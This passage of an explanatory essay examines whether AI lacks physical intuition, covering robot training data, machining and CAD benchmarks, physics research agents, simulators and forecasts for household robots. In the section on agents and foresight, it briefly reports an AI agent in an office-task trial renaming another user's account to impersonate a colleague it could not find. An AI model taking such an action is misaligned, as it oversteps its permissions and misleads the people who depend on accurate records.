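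Such an illusion could arise because people remember the surprising cases. Sorting a list of names is easy for both people and computers, and forecasting next year's share prices is hard for both, but people rarely mention these cases when they talk about AI. A fair test would draw tasks at random from a long list, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and check whether the tasks that are easier for people tend to be harder for machines.

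This is a good criticism of the paradox as a general law. But researchers have directly measured the particular gap between proving theorems and tidying kitchens, and that gap still needs its own explanation.

Generalist has found one piece of evidence for Moravec's view. When it trained models of different sizes on its recordings, those with 1 billion parameters stopped improving with more data, while those with 7 billion kept improving. Researchers had seen language models stall this way only at around 10 million parameters. The company takes this as a sign that physical skill needs more computation than abstract reasoning. If so, the problem is fairly easy to fix, because 7 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards.

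### Predicting the wrong thing

LeCun's deeper objection is to predicting pixels. Models can predict words because a vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. A model that has to predict every pixel anyway produces a blurry average of the possible frames.

Scientists get round this problem by choosing what to ignore. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun gives the example of the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. He wants AI to learn such simplifications for itself, which is the purpose of V-JEPA's abstract representations. He told Fridman that his colleagues at Meta had spent about ten years trying to get AI to learn from video by predicting pixels, which had been a complete failure.

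His best evidence is that V-JEPA far outperformed a pixel-predicting model on the first IntPhys test. But that lead almost vanished on the harder version, and probes later detected plenty of physical information inside a pixel model.

Robot policies are a bigger problem for LeCun's view. π0.7, which folded shirts with arms it had never used for laundry, is built on a model that learned by predicting words. LeCun could fairly answer that the skill didn't come from predicting words, since a vision-language model without robot training failed at all the Olympic chores after the same practice. Even so, predicting words prepares a network well to learn physical skills, so it is hardly a dead end.

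Predicting video seems to help as well. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a model trained to predict future video and a robot's actions together. The paper credits this training with giving the model prior knowledge of physics. DreamZero adapted to a new robot after 30 minutes of unstructured "play" data.

The evidence that LeCun's kind of model plans well is fragile. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports an independent attempt to reproduce LeWorldModel, which LeCun helped develop. The released paper and settings specified two different ways to run the same test. The same trained model scored 84% one way and 14% the other, and changing how the goal was set lowered the score to 8%.

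In his 2024 lecture, LeCun also argued that language models' errors compound. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 500 tokens, that is 0.7%. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but models solving mazes in text do back up when they hit a wall. In the same lecture, LeCun listed mathematics among the things language models were not good for, and AI has since proved famous open conjectures. He now holds that systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best are no longer pure language models. He may be right, but then a limit on pure language models is weak evidence of a limit on the systems companies build.

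### Hands that can't feel

Most robots lack the sense that people use to find a particular shirt in a full gym bag without looking. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*, which gives this example, explains that the hand and wrist recognise things by texture, shape and resistance.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made the fullest argument that dexterity depends on touch. One of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, according to his *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that companies can't teach robots dexterity by showing them videos of people, because video doesn't record what the fingers feel. He cited an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips struggled to pick up and light a match, despite seeing it clearly. He added that speech and image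 recognition succeeded because engineers already had good ways to capture sound and pictures, but they have nothing comparable for touch.

Teleoperation doesn't solve this. Construction Physics notes that the operators often can't feel what the robot is holding, so their recordings contain little good dexterous work to copy.

Several vision-only results count against Brooks. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key without force sensors. A model from Dyna Robotics, which learned from video of people before practising on robots, went from 0% to 90% success at turning a key in a lockbox as the amount of video grew. Cameras can evidently replace touch when the contact or its effects are visible, but not inside a gym bag, where neither is visible.

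Some tasks are impossible simply because of the robot's hardware. Physical Intelligence skipped the dress shirt task in the Humanoid Olympics because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, which more training could not have fixed. IBM reports that the start-up Genesis AI has built a robot hand that closely copies a human one. Workers wear matching sensor gloves, so the company can transfer their recorded movements to the robot fairly directly.

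Having a person control the same robot is a good way to find out whether the body or the software is at fault. If the person does no better, the software probably isn't the bottleneck. Expert operators using the heavy UR5e arms succeeded at folding shirts about as often as π0.7 did, so the arms and the controls may be largely to blame for the remaining failures. People controlling the wheeled robot in Butter-Bench did far better than any language model, so the robot's body was good enough and the model was the problem.

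Slow response is a separate limit. General-purpose models are too slow to control a legged robot in real time, but engineers can use a small network for fast movements. In June 2025 Physical Intelligence presented a system that keeps a large robot model fast and precise despite delays.

### What more data buys

If data is the bottleneck, robots should improve steadily as they get more of it. Researchers have measured this several times, and *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes the most useful comparison. It trained one version of a model on 5,000 hours of robot recordings and another on 5,000 hours of first-person video of people. Software estimated the position of the hands in the video and converted it into approximate gripper movements. It then trained both versions on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks.

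The version trained on video of people predicted a robot's actions with 24% less error. Its success rate on a real robot was 52.5% higher in familiar conditions and 90% higher in unfamiliar ones. These are relative gains, so 90% higher could mean 76% rather than 40%. On tasks missing from the practice set, more robot data soon stopped helping, but more human video continued to help.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to variety. Robots record at fixed workstations, where they follow scripts and often stand idle, while the people in the videos move through kitchens, workshops and gardens. The researchers selected the human video for diversity, so the comparison slightly favours it, but the comparison still suggests Goldberg was too pessimistic about video. Rough estimates of hand movement are good enough for the first stage of training, as long as some precise robot data follows.

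The improvement follows a simple formula:

error = a − b × ln(hours of video)

On the unfamiliar tasks, the error fell from 0.0234 after 100 hours to 0.0204 after 5,000, or by about 0.0005 with each doubling of the data. If that trend continued, halving the remaining error would take about 3 billion hours, ten times Goldberg's estimate of all the video on YouTube. *EgoScale* (2026) found the same kind of trend with up to 20,854 hours of human video, and *Motus2* (2026) found it with footage from paired cameras.

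Prediction error can make progress look slower than it is, however. In August 2026 Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, which trained on more than a million hours of human video. According to gmagazine, its error on new human video was proportional to D^−0.018, where D is the number of hours. Ten times as much video lowers such an error by only 4%, and a thousand times as much by 12%. Yet over that range the robots' average score on 14 tasks, after some practice on robots, more than doubled:

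| Hours of human video | Average score on 14 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

A small reduction in error can be enough to hit a keyhole. Success on the lockbox task stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and then jumped to 90%.

Dyna Robotics says performance improves without a plateau, but the last tenfold increase in training hours added 8 points, after the previous one added 17. If the next one added the average of 11 points, a model trained on Wang's 10 million hours would score about 64%. Dyna also chose the 14 tasks and scored them itself. Topic Queue reports that JD, a Chinese company, also found no levelling off, over a narrower range of about 5,300 to 53,000 hours.

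Generalist found a similar law for its own recordings and announced that robotics is "no longer limited by data", while it was collecting another 10,000 hours a week. It also found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also treats diversity as something to increase separately from hours, and its tests, in which the robot has to complete the task, confirm that diversity helps.

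Broad training also reduces how much data a robot needs for each new task. In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model attempted ten short, simple tasks, such as opening a jar or a zip. After a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and without any further training, it succeeded in 59% of attempts. Five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%, so the robot no longer needed a huge collection of recordings for each one.

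These results favour the data explanation, provided data means varied experience linked to actions, not just hours of footage. They also weaken the claims that robots can't progress without a new training objective or a sense of touch, since most of the gains came without either.

They don't explain why machines need so much data. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and can put toys in a basket, while DYNA-2 was trained on 60 times as many hours of recordings of people and averaged 53% on its tasks. The child may have a head start from evolution, a better way of learning, or both. If researchers found a training method even ten times as efficient, the half a million hours of recordings that companies like Generalist already have would be as useful as 5 million are now.

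## Whether the lack limits AI outside robotics

A household robot plainly suffers from its lack of physical intuition. But most AI systems have no body, and a program that drafts contracts will never drop a glass. The argument's third premise, that something important depends on physical intuition, could therefore mean three different things:

1. The lack limits robots.
2. It limits reasoning about physical matters at a screen, such as planning how to make a metal part.
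3. It limits intelligence in general, even in work that has nothing to do with objects.

The first claim is largely true, although robots have learned through practice to fold T-shirts and sort packages well, perhaps with little foresight. The other two are harder to judge, and they matter to more people, because far more people use AI through a screen than through a robot.

### Machining a brass part

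In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025), Adam Karvonen tested the leading models of the time on a job he considered routine for a machinist. Karvonen is an AI researcher who has also machined prototype parts for rocket engines. He showed each model a brass part and asked for a detailed plan to make it on a computer-controlled mill and lathe. The part was a thin rod, 3/16 of an inch (4.8 mm) across and more than ten times as long. It had fragile threads, two flat faces and some threaded holes near one end, and a hole drilled crosswise near the other.

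Most models failed to recognize the part's shape, before any physical reasoning was needed. Those from OpenAI and Anthropic missed the flat faces or the holes, or described holes that didn't exist. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the part's features well enough for Karvonen to judge its physical reasoning, and it did so in about one attempt in four.

Gemini ignored the fact that a thin rod bends. If a lathe grips a rod at one end and the tool pushes sideways on the other, the deflection depends on the rod's dimensions:

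deflection ∝ length³ ÷ diameter⁴

A rod twice as long bends eight times as far, and a rod half as thick bends 16 times as far. So a slender rod bends away from the tool or vibrates against it (machinists call this vibration chatter), and either spoils the part. When Karvonen raised the problem, Gemini suggested supporting the free end with a tailstock, a standard remedy for long parts. But a tailstock presses along the rod's length, which could bow brass this thin.

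Karvonen would start with a much thicker bar, perhaps 3/4 inch, and cut it to its final diameter in one deep pass. This bar is four times as thick as the finished rod, so by the formula it bends only 1/256 as far, and the tool is always cutting beside stiff metal. Textbooks usually recommend several light passes, so someone who had only read about machining probably wouldn't think of this.

Gemini also made a spatial mistake, unrelated to the properties of brass. It proposed clamping one end of the rod in a block, machining the other end, and then turning the block to drill the crosswise hole. But the hole belongs in the end that is inside the block, so the drill would hit the block first. This is a failure of physical intuition in the ordinary sense, since even babies expect solid objects not to pass through each other.

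Karvonen blamed a lack of data. Programmers leave behind code and a record of every change, while machinists teach each other in person and write little down. His test used a single part, he graded the plans himself, and the models he tested are now old.

A similar test in 2026 had better results. *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, from the newsletter amodo, found that models usually put the operations in the right order. They were also good at choosing the stock and how to hold it, even though some of the wrong bars were almost suitable. But no model produced a working plan for the harder of the two parts. A plan that scored 95% usually still failed, because the missing 5% tended to include a mistake that would ruin the job.

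The most recent evidence is from *MillBill* (2026), which had agents write complete machining programs for 100 parts and then ran the programs in simulation. GPT-6 Astra's programs left an average of 94.3% of each part's surface within 0.1 mm of the design. The agents mainly made geometric errors in converting coordinates when the part had to lie on its side and in allowing for the size of the tool. Astra made few of these errors. But the simulation leaves out clamping, bending and vibration, which Gemini got wrong, so Astra might still have trouble with Karvonen's brass rod.

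### Designing parts

Before anyone can machine a part, somebody has to design it, usually with computer-aided design (CAD) software. A CAD model is typically a series of editable steps, such as drawing a circle, stretching it into a cylinder and cutting a hole.

*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 17,900 industrial parts in 106 families, including gears, springs and drills. The models have to write programs that reproduce a part shown in pictures, edit existing programs and answer questions about them. In May 2026, they usually got the outer shape roughly right, but they lost fine details and replaced twisted or curved forms with simple straight ones.

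Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a BenchCAD score of 95.9%, up from 83.3% for the company's previous model. The best general-purpose model in the original paper had scored 0.318 out of 1 on writing programs from pictures. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two scales may not match, but models have clearly got much better at this test.

AI systems do worse on other tasks. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) sets 100 tasks in FreeCAD, a free design program. The best system, which used Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 61.0%. It averaged 84.7% on the 40 tasks that began with an engineering drawing, which implies about 45% on the 60 that began with a written description. One of those descriptions specifies 86 dimensions. The marking is also strict, and a volume error of 1% earns no credit for volume. A model earns credit for a dimension only if the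 checking software can find it in the file, so some of the lost marks may reflect how the model recorded its dimensions more than bad design.

Most of this work requires spatial cognition but hardly any intuitive physics, because nothing in a CAD drawing falls, bends or slips. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) came closer to testing intuitive physics by checking whether a part responds to a load as the reference design does, and whether two parts connect through a working joint. The load test was difficult for eight models. In assembly tasks, they often identified the right region but selected the wrong joint or surfaces.

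Human engineers calculate important loads rather than judge them by eye. A model that fails the load test may therefore be bad at engineering calculation without lacking any physical intuition that a cat has. The clearest evidence for the second claim is still Gemini's drill running into its own clamp, but newer models seem to make that kind of mistake less often.

### A physicist's hunch

Research physics looks like a better place to find a lack of physical intuition, because physicists have complained of it. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) collects 56 tasks from 42 physicists, all based on their own research. An AI agent gets a short brief, like one from a supervisor at the start of a project, and has ten hours to produce numbers that pass automatic tests and a paper that satisfies an AI reviewer. Each system attempted every task three times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5,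 passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%.

Physicists then read GPT-6 Astra's attempts to find out what had gone wrong. Of the 143 that the graders had failed, 48% involved reasoning that wasn't rigorous enough. In some of these, the agent had checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result. Missing intuition played a part in 34% and poor use of the literature in 27%, and some attempts were counted in several categories. Mistakes in physics were less common. The physicists also found that nine of the 143 should have passed.

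But this kind of intuition is different from a cat's, which is about things it can see and touch. It takes years of research, not just experience with everyday objects, to develop a physicist's sense of which of many known effects matters. In one task, a laser had pushed atoms into a highly excited state. The agents listed possible sources of error but forgot that such atoms decay, which a specialist would have thought of at once. In other tasks, they kept adjusting the wrong setting while the real fault was elsewhere.

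In one task closer to everyday experience, agents had to find safe settings for soldering a circuit board. Their estimates of the risk of a short circuit didn't rise even when there was clearly too much solder paste. Someone who has watched two puddles spread and join could guess that extra molten solder might bridge two contacts.

The physicists had spent about 270 days on average on the original projects, while the system had at most ten hours per attempt. A 27% pass rate within that limit is remarkable for a system that is said not to understand the physical world.

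### Agents and foresight

LeCun supports the third claim by arguing that an agent can't choose well without predicting the consequences of its actions. He told Gamble that reasoning is a kind of search through these predictions for a series of actions that reaches the agent's goal. In his view, language models have nothing to search through. They produce one token after another, and writing out their reasoning is a very inefficient imitation of search. He makes an exception for coding and mathematics because manipulating symbols is itself the reasoning there.

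This is a good argument that agents need foresight, but it doesn't establish that they need *physical* foresight. An agent that books train tickets has to predict what will happen when it presses "pay", and knowing how a glass falls won't help. LeCun also wants models that can predict the behaviour of jet engines, chemical processes and a patient's blood sugar, all of which go far beyond what a cat knows. To support the third claim, he would have to show that a machine can't learn to predict such things, or the effects of pressing "pay", without first learning how everyday objects behave.

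Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, makes a similar case about common sense, meaning knowledge of objects, people and time that is too obvious to mention. In *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, written around the end of 2024, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis predicted that agents would not work well until AI had made major progress on common sense. Some of their evidence was physical. One model's output implied that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth. They also cited a trial of 175 office tasks in which the best model completed only 24%. One agent in that trial couldn't find the colleague it needed to message, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

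Physical intuition wouldn't have prevented one agent's absurd decision to rename a colleague, or helped another agent that wrote plain text into a Word document. These failures support Marcus's view that agents lacked common sense, which includes much more than a cat understands.

Agents have improved a lot since then. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6%, with partial credit, on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. That still isn't reliable, so LeCun and Marcus may be right that something is missing, but it's unclear whether that is physical intuition. Researchers could test this by copying Figure's experiment with its household robots. They would train two otherwise identical models, give only one a large amount of physical data, and compare them at office work.

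### Proofs, programs and unfamiliar games

AI does well at many hard tasks outside robotics, which suggests that intelligence in general does not depend on physical intuition. Models write proofs that a computer can check line by line, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Astra solves 98% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous record of 240.

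LeCun can accept all of this, since he exempts coding and mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 is more awkward for him. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan ahead. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9%. In a run at a slightly different setting, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. Before launch, the organisers had expected that people would still need fewer moves than AI.

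The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model decides to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves. The games were the same, so Astra could work out nearly all of them, and the lower score mostly reflects the loss of that earlier reasoning.

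In its notes, Astra recorded each game as a compact set of rules, positions and planned moves, in a shorthand it invented as it went. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and wrote a separate program to compare its predictions with what happened. It was predicting the consequences of its actions and searching for a plan, which LeCun says language models can't do. LeCun might reply that this is no longer a pure language model, as he does about systems that pick the best of many answers.

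A stronger reply is that the games are discrete and rule-bound. The same move in the same position always has the same result, and the guards wait while the model thinks. A few lines of code can completely describe such a world, but not a kitchen, where a wet plate slips at an angle nobody has measured. ARC Prize itself says that its games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

So Astra's success doesn't show that it could manage in a kitchen, but it does count against the third claim, because much valuable work is more like the games than like kitchen work. Spreadsheets, tax returns and computer programs all follow written rules. Other work, such as negotiating with an angry customer, doesn't follow written rules but isn't physical either.

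### Using a simulator instead

A model that lacks physical intuition might not need it if it can get the same answers from a tool, such as a physics simulator. Marcus and Davis say simulation works well only if the task is prediction, an accurate model of the physics is available, the shapes and physical properties are known accurately, and a precise answer is useful.

Milling a part from a CAD file meets all four, as long as nothing bends or slips. *MillBill* takes advantage of this. In its system, a language model chooses only the operations, tools and cutting settings, while ordinary geometry software works out the tool's path, simulates the cut and reports any errors back. The average share of the surface within 0.1 mm of the design was:

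| Who works out the tool's path | Surface within 0.1 mm |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the uncut block) | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, writing its own code | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% |
| Geometry software, no language model | 97.0% |
| Geometry software, with Qwen3.8-27B choosing operations and tools | 97.4% |

The small model did worse on its own than leaving the metal alone, but it beat Astra when combined with the software. The comparison slightly favors the combined system, which could try up to three times, while Astra got no feedback on its programs. With only one try, the combined system would have scored 95.6%. The software was also nearly as good without a language model, so in this job it replaces most of the model's physical reasoning as well as its intuition.

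Simulation is unreliable when an important property is unknown. For example, a box on a 20-degree ramp will slide if the coefficient of friction is less than 0.36, the tangent of the slope's angle. If the coefficient is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.5, the box could start to slide at any angle from about 17 to 27 degrees, so even a perfect simulator can't determine whether it will stay put. The same problem arose when PhysMind built simulations from video. Chatter is hard to simulate for the same reason, because it depends on how firmly the machine grips the part and how worn the tool is.

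A person who is unsure how an object will behave can push it to find out. AI models can experiment too, but they aren't very good at it yet. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 105 problems that they had to solve by pushing, moving and measuring things in a simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 67% with 20 rounds of experiments and 30% with five. GPT-5.5 scored about 50% however many rounds it had. The models mostly understood the physics but planned their experiments badly. For example, one model had to find the angle at which an object would begin to slide. It read off the slope's current angle and gave that as its answer, although it had three of its five rounds left and could have tilted the slope until the object moved.

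These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may plan better. But a simulator is only part of the solution, because someone has to know what to try in it. That judgement is more like the hunches the physicists found lacking in Astra than like a cat's sense of balance.

A language model can also compensate for missing physical intuition by leaving the physical work to a robot's own software. Anthropic had teams of people program a robot dog, and less than a year later gave the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. Without human help, the model was about 20 times as fast as the fastest team, but it still struggled to make the robot move a beach ball precisely. A language model can set up the robot's sensors and tell it where to go, but nudging a ball into place requires small corrections at the right moment. The model can't always fix a weak control policy by supervising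 it either, and in Anthropic's other trials the supervising model often made things worse.

A simulator is too slow to help with anything that is already falling, because a glass would land before a model had begun to describe the scene. A model can sometimes avoid this delay by setting up a simulation in advance and training a small, fast policy in it, as engineers do for walking robots. This works for accidents that somebody has thought to simulate, but the waiter with the sliding glass has had no warning and has probably never practised with that tray.

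## When the gap will close

Some roboticists expect robots to run households by 2030, while others expect robots' hands to be far worse than human ones well after 2036. They disagree partly because they have different achievements in mind. At least four could count as closing the gap:

1. A model judges whether events are possible as well as people do, even in unfamiliar kinds of scene.
2. A robot moves reliably through homes it has never seen, including their clutter and stairs.
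3. A robot does unfamiliar household tasks reliably enough that people would pay for it.
4. General-purpose robots are in wide use in homes.

The fourth could come before the third. The company 1X sells a home robot named Neo for $20,000, or rents it out for $499 a month, and its employees control the robot remotely for more complex chores. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried Neo, it didn't complete any task entirely on its own, according to SUCCESS's *Home Robots Are Here*. If enough customers accept remote operators seeing inside their homes through the robot's cameras, such machines could become common without much physical intuition. Simpler robots are already common. People bought almost 34.2 million consumer service robots in 2025, mostly machines for particular jobs such as vacuuming, according to 24 Техно's *Опрос SoftServe показал, когда роботы станут частью повседневной жизни*.

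### Dates for each threshold

Dated forecasts of the first threshold are scarce. The closest comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. It asked when an AI system that had spent time in a virtual world could write down the equations governing it. The median answer was 14.8 years, or 2031. But writing those equations requires formal physics, which a baby doesn't need to expect a toy to fall. LeCun says that today's models won't lead to human-level intelligence, but that forecast is about methods and gives no date.

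A model may well match people on a particular test soon. Stanford HAI notes that AI now masters within months tests meant to stay hard for years. But a human-level score wouldn't by itself show that a model had reached the threshold, since a method that can't tell a video from the same video played backward already scores close to human level on IntPhys 2.

Brooks gives the clearest dates for the second threshold. On 1 January 2018 he predicted when a robot would be able to get around "just about any US home, with its steps, its clutter, its narrow pathways". He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In July 2026 he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that there had still been no such demonstration and that both product dates were in danger. He dismissed the homes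 in humanoid videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways. Astra has since guided a humanoid around an unfamiliar kitchen, but that was a single room without stairs.

The third threshold has attracted the most forecasts. Holson, who proposed the Humanoid Olympic Games, used to think home robots were "at least 15 years away" but now says "at least six", according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. That would mean about 2032 at the earliest.

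Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is more optimistic. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Patel asked him in September 2025 when a robot would run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine first said it would probably take fewer than ten years, then, when pressed for a median, said "I think five is a good median", or 2030. He gave the number reluctantly, and he has an interest in an early date because his company makes models for such robots. He prefers to ask when robots will be useful enough to start learning from their own work, which he hoped would take only a year or two.

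Forecasting platforms define the threshold more exactly. The question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, covers robots developed before 2030. To count, a robot must do at least five kinds of chores in real homes as well as most people do, taking at most five times as long and needing human help in at most 5% of attempts. Traders put the chance at 67% in January 2025 and 49% in December. On Metaculus (2024), 53 people had answered a similar question by October 2025. Their median forecast was August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038.

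Those figures predate Astra's release, and more recent ones may be higher. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be commercially available for less than $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% the previous October. But such a robot could still be bad at chores.

Company leaders tend to give the earliest dates for wide use, and they need investors to believe them. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects robots in 10% of US households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. By contrast, the estimate on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was 3.47 million sold worldwide for domestic tasks before 2031. GigaAI, a Chinese start-up, plans to put its two-armed, wheeled household robot in shops in June 2027 for about $15,000, according to Fast Company's *China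 is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*. Mark Rolston, who designed a humanoid for another company, told the magazine that any humanoid entering a home in 2026 was "not gonna do anything".

Robot companies are more credible when they give late dates, because late dates are bad for sales. UniX AI reportedly ships 100 home robots a month, yet in July 2026 its representative Xu Xianwei said that a robot able to do all housework could take five to ten years or longer, according to Mail.ru's *Разработчики назвали сроки появления домашних роботов-гуманоидов*. The robots on the company's stand cooked about ten times more slowly than a person. Boston Dynamics is aiming at factories first, and Kurir's *Roboti ulaze u naše domove 2030* mentions a home version around 2035.

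Engineers who build robots don't expect them to be widely used soon either. SoftServe, an IT company, polled its own robotics engineers, and 24 Техно published the results in October 2026. Of the respondents, 44% thought robots would become a normal part of life in ordinary households in five to ten years, and 41% thought it would take more than ten.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The 2016 survey is old enough to check. Grace and colleagues gave each milestone an exact definition, and several of the predicted dates have passed:

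| Milestone | Median forecast | Implied date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 5.6 years | Early 2022 | Missed |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised hardware | 8.4 years | Late 2024 | Missed |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 11.8 years | Early 2028 | Not yet due; a robot has beaten the 100-metre record |
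| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 33.8 years | 2050 | AI already proves theorems far beyond contest level |

The researchers expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI could match the best mathematics students, but AI reached the mathematics milestone first. Despite their expertise in machine learning, they made the mistake that Moravec's paradox describes.

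The laundry-folding milestone is now more than four years late. Rivière and Denain report that the best commercial robot folds napkins at about 60% of human speed, and that Physical Intelligence's robots take at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans. The LEGO milestone is also late. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a machine to match even a kindergarten child at LEGO until March 2027.

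Researchers in later surveys were more cautious about laundry. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in 2019, 16 researchers gave a median chance of 55% that a robot would reach the milestone within ten years and 92% within 20. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers still thought it at least 50% likely within ten years. For 15 of the 18 milestones that can be compared with 2016, the predicted date had moved later.

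Those surveys counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try, even if nobody could buy the result, which is a fairly low bar. The answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In 2023, researchers gave 2047 as the year by which there was a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but they gave 2116 when asked about every *occupation*, which is nearly the same thing. A single median from such a survey is therefore weak evidence about household robots.

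Brooks has a better record, but most of his predictions are easy to get right. He usually predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which is correct whether it happens a year later, 50 years later or never. In July 2026 he scored two of his robot predictions as correct 18 months early because he saw so little progress. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that none would carry packages from a van into a house. He admits he has been a little too optimistic overall. He has a commercial interest too, because his current company makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories, not humanoids for homes.

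Brooks has also predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", which could prove too pessimistic. Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands already match or surpass human hands in dexterity, although they are much less sensitive. Brooks could still be right, because a hand that can make every human movement is of little use until a policy can control it reliably at work.

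Holson made the opposite error from the survey respondents. He expected robots to take 12 to 18 months to do the hardest Olympic chores, but they did nearly all of them in about three months. Robots have tended to demonstrate skills sooner than experts expected but take longer than expected to perform them dependably.

### Extrapolating from recent progress

The argument that the gap will close soon starts from the pace of recent progress, such as the gains between Google DeepMind's July and November 2026 robot models. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, thinks the remaining problem is reliable dexterity. Once robots have that, he told Hindustan Times, existing AI can already combine their movements into complex tasks. He expects that before the end of 2028 there will be a robot that can assemble copies of itself.

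This argument assumes progress will continue at the same pace, and even then the date depends on how reliable a robot has to be. Figure's robots failed in 44% of trials in unfamiliar homes. If that rate halved every year from the end of 2026, it would fall below 5% in early 2030, below 1% in mid-2032 and below 0.1% in autumn 2035. The same trend could therefore support Levine's date or one more than five years later.

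Nobody has shown that the failure rate will keep halving. Holson told Scientific American that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data. If each halving also took ten times as much, a company with half a million hours of recordings would need 5 billion hours after four yearly halvings. However, better training methods could reduce the amount needed, as broad pretraining already has.

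The argument also assumes that the benchmarks measure the right ability. Stanford HAI reports 89.4% success on RLBench, a set of simulated object-handling tasks, compared with 12% on real household tasks. Someone extrapolating from the simulated scores alone would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

Brooks has another explanation for why progress looks so fast. He says a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to produce solid laboratory demonstrations, and then a gold rush follows, with major improvements to the same idea every six months or so. People can easily mistake that pace for a permanent one. The warning is fair, but we can't use it to predict when the current rush will end, and language models have kept improving for years after their own rush began.

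### Fifteen years from road to passenger

The argument for a late date starts from the delay between a demonstration and a product. Holson's example is Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, whose cars were driving on roads in 2009, though he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. If household robots reached a similar stage in 2025, when Physical Intelligence's robots did most of the Olympic chores, the same 15-year delay would put them on sale in 2040.

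The length of the delay depends on what counts as its start and end. Holson's ride came 37 years after Brooks attended a 1987 talk that showed a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich. Waymo was providing about 450,000 trips a week in five US cities in 2025, but the delay is not over if the cars have to work without human help. Remote staff still give them guidance in ambiguous situations, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

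This dependence became obvious on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. In May 2026 the company stopped using motorways after several safety incidents. A household robot could similarly go on sale long before it can work without help.

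Levine told Patel why robots might not take as long as self-driving cars did. Machine perception was poor in 2009, so a car could do well in an engineered demonstration and then fail on unfamiliar streets. Today's models also have some common sense. They can predict what might happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign, which no self-driving car could have done in 2009. Levine's best point is that many household mistakes do little harm, so a robot can learn from them. It can see that it has folded a shirt badly and try again, whereas a car can't safely learn by crashing.

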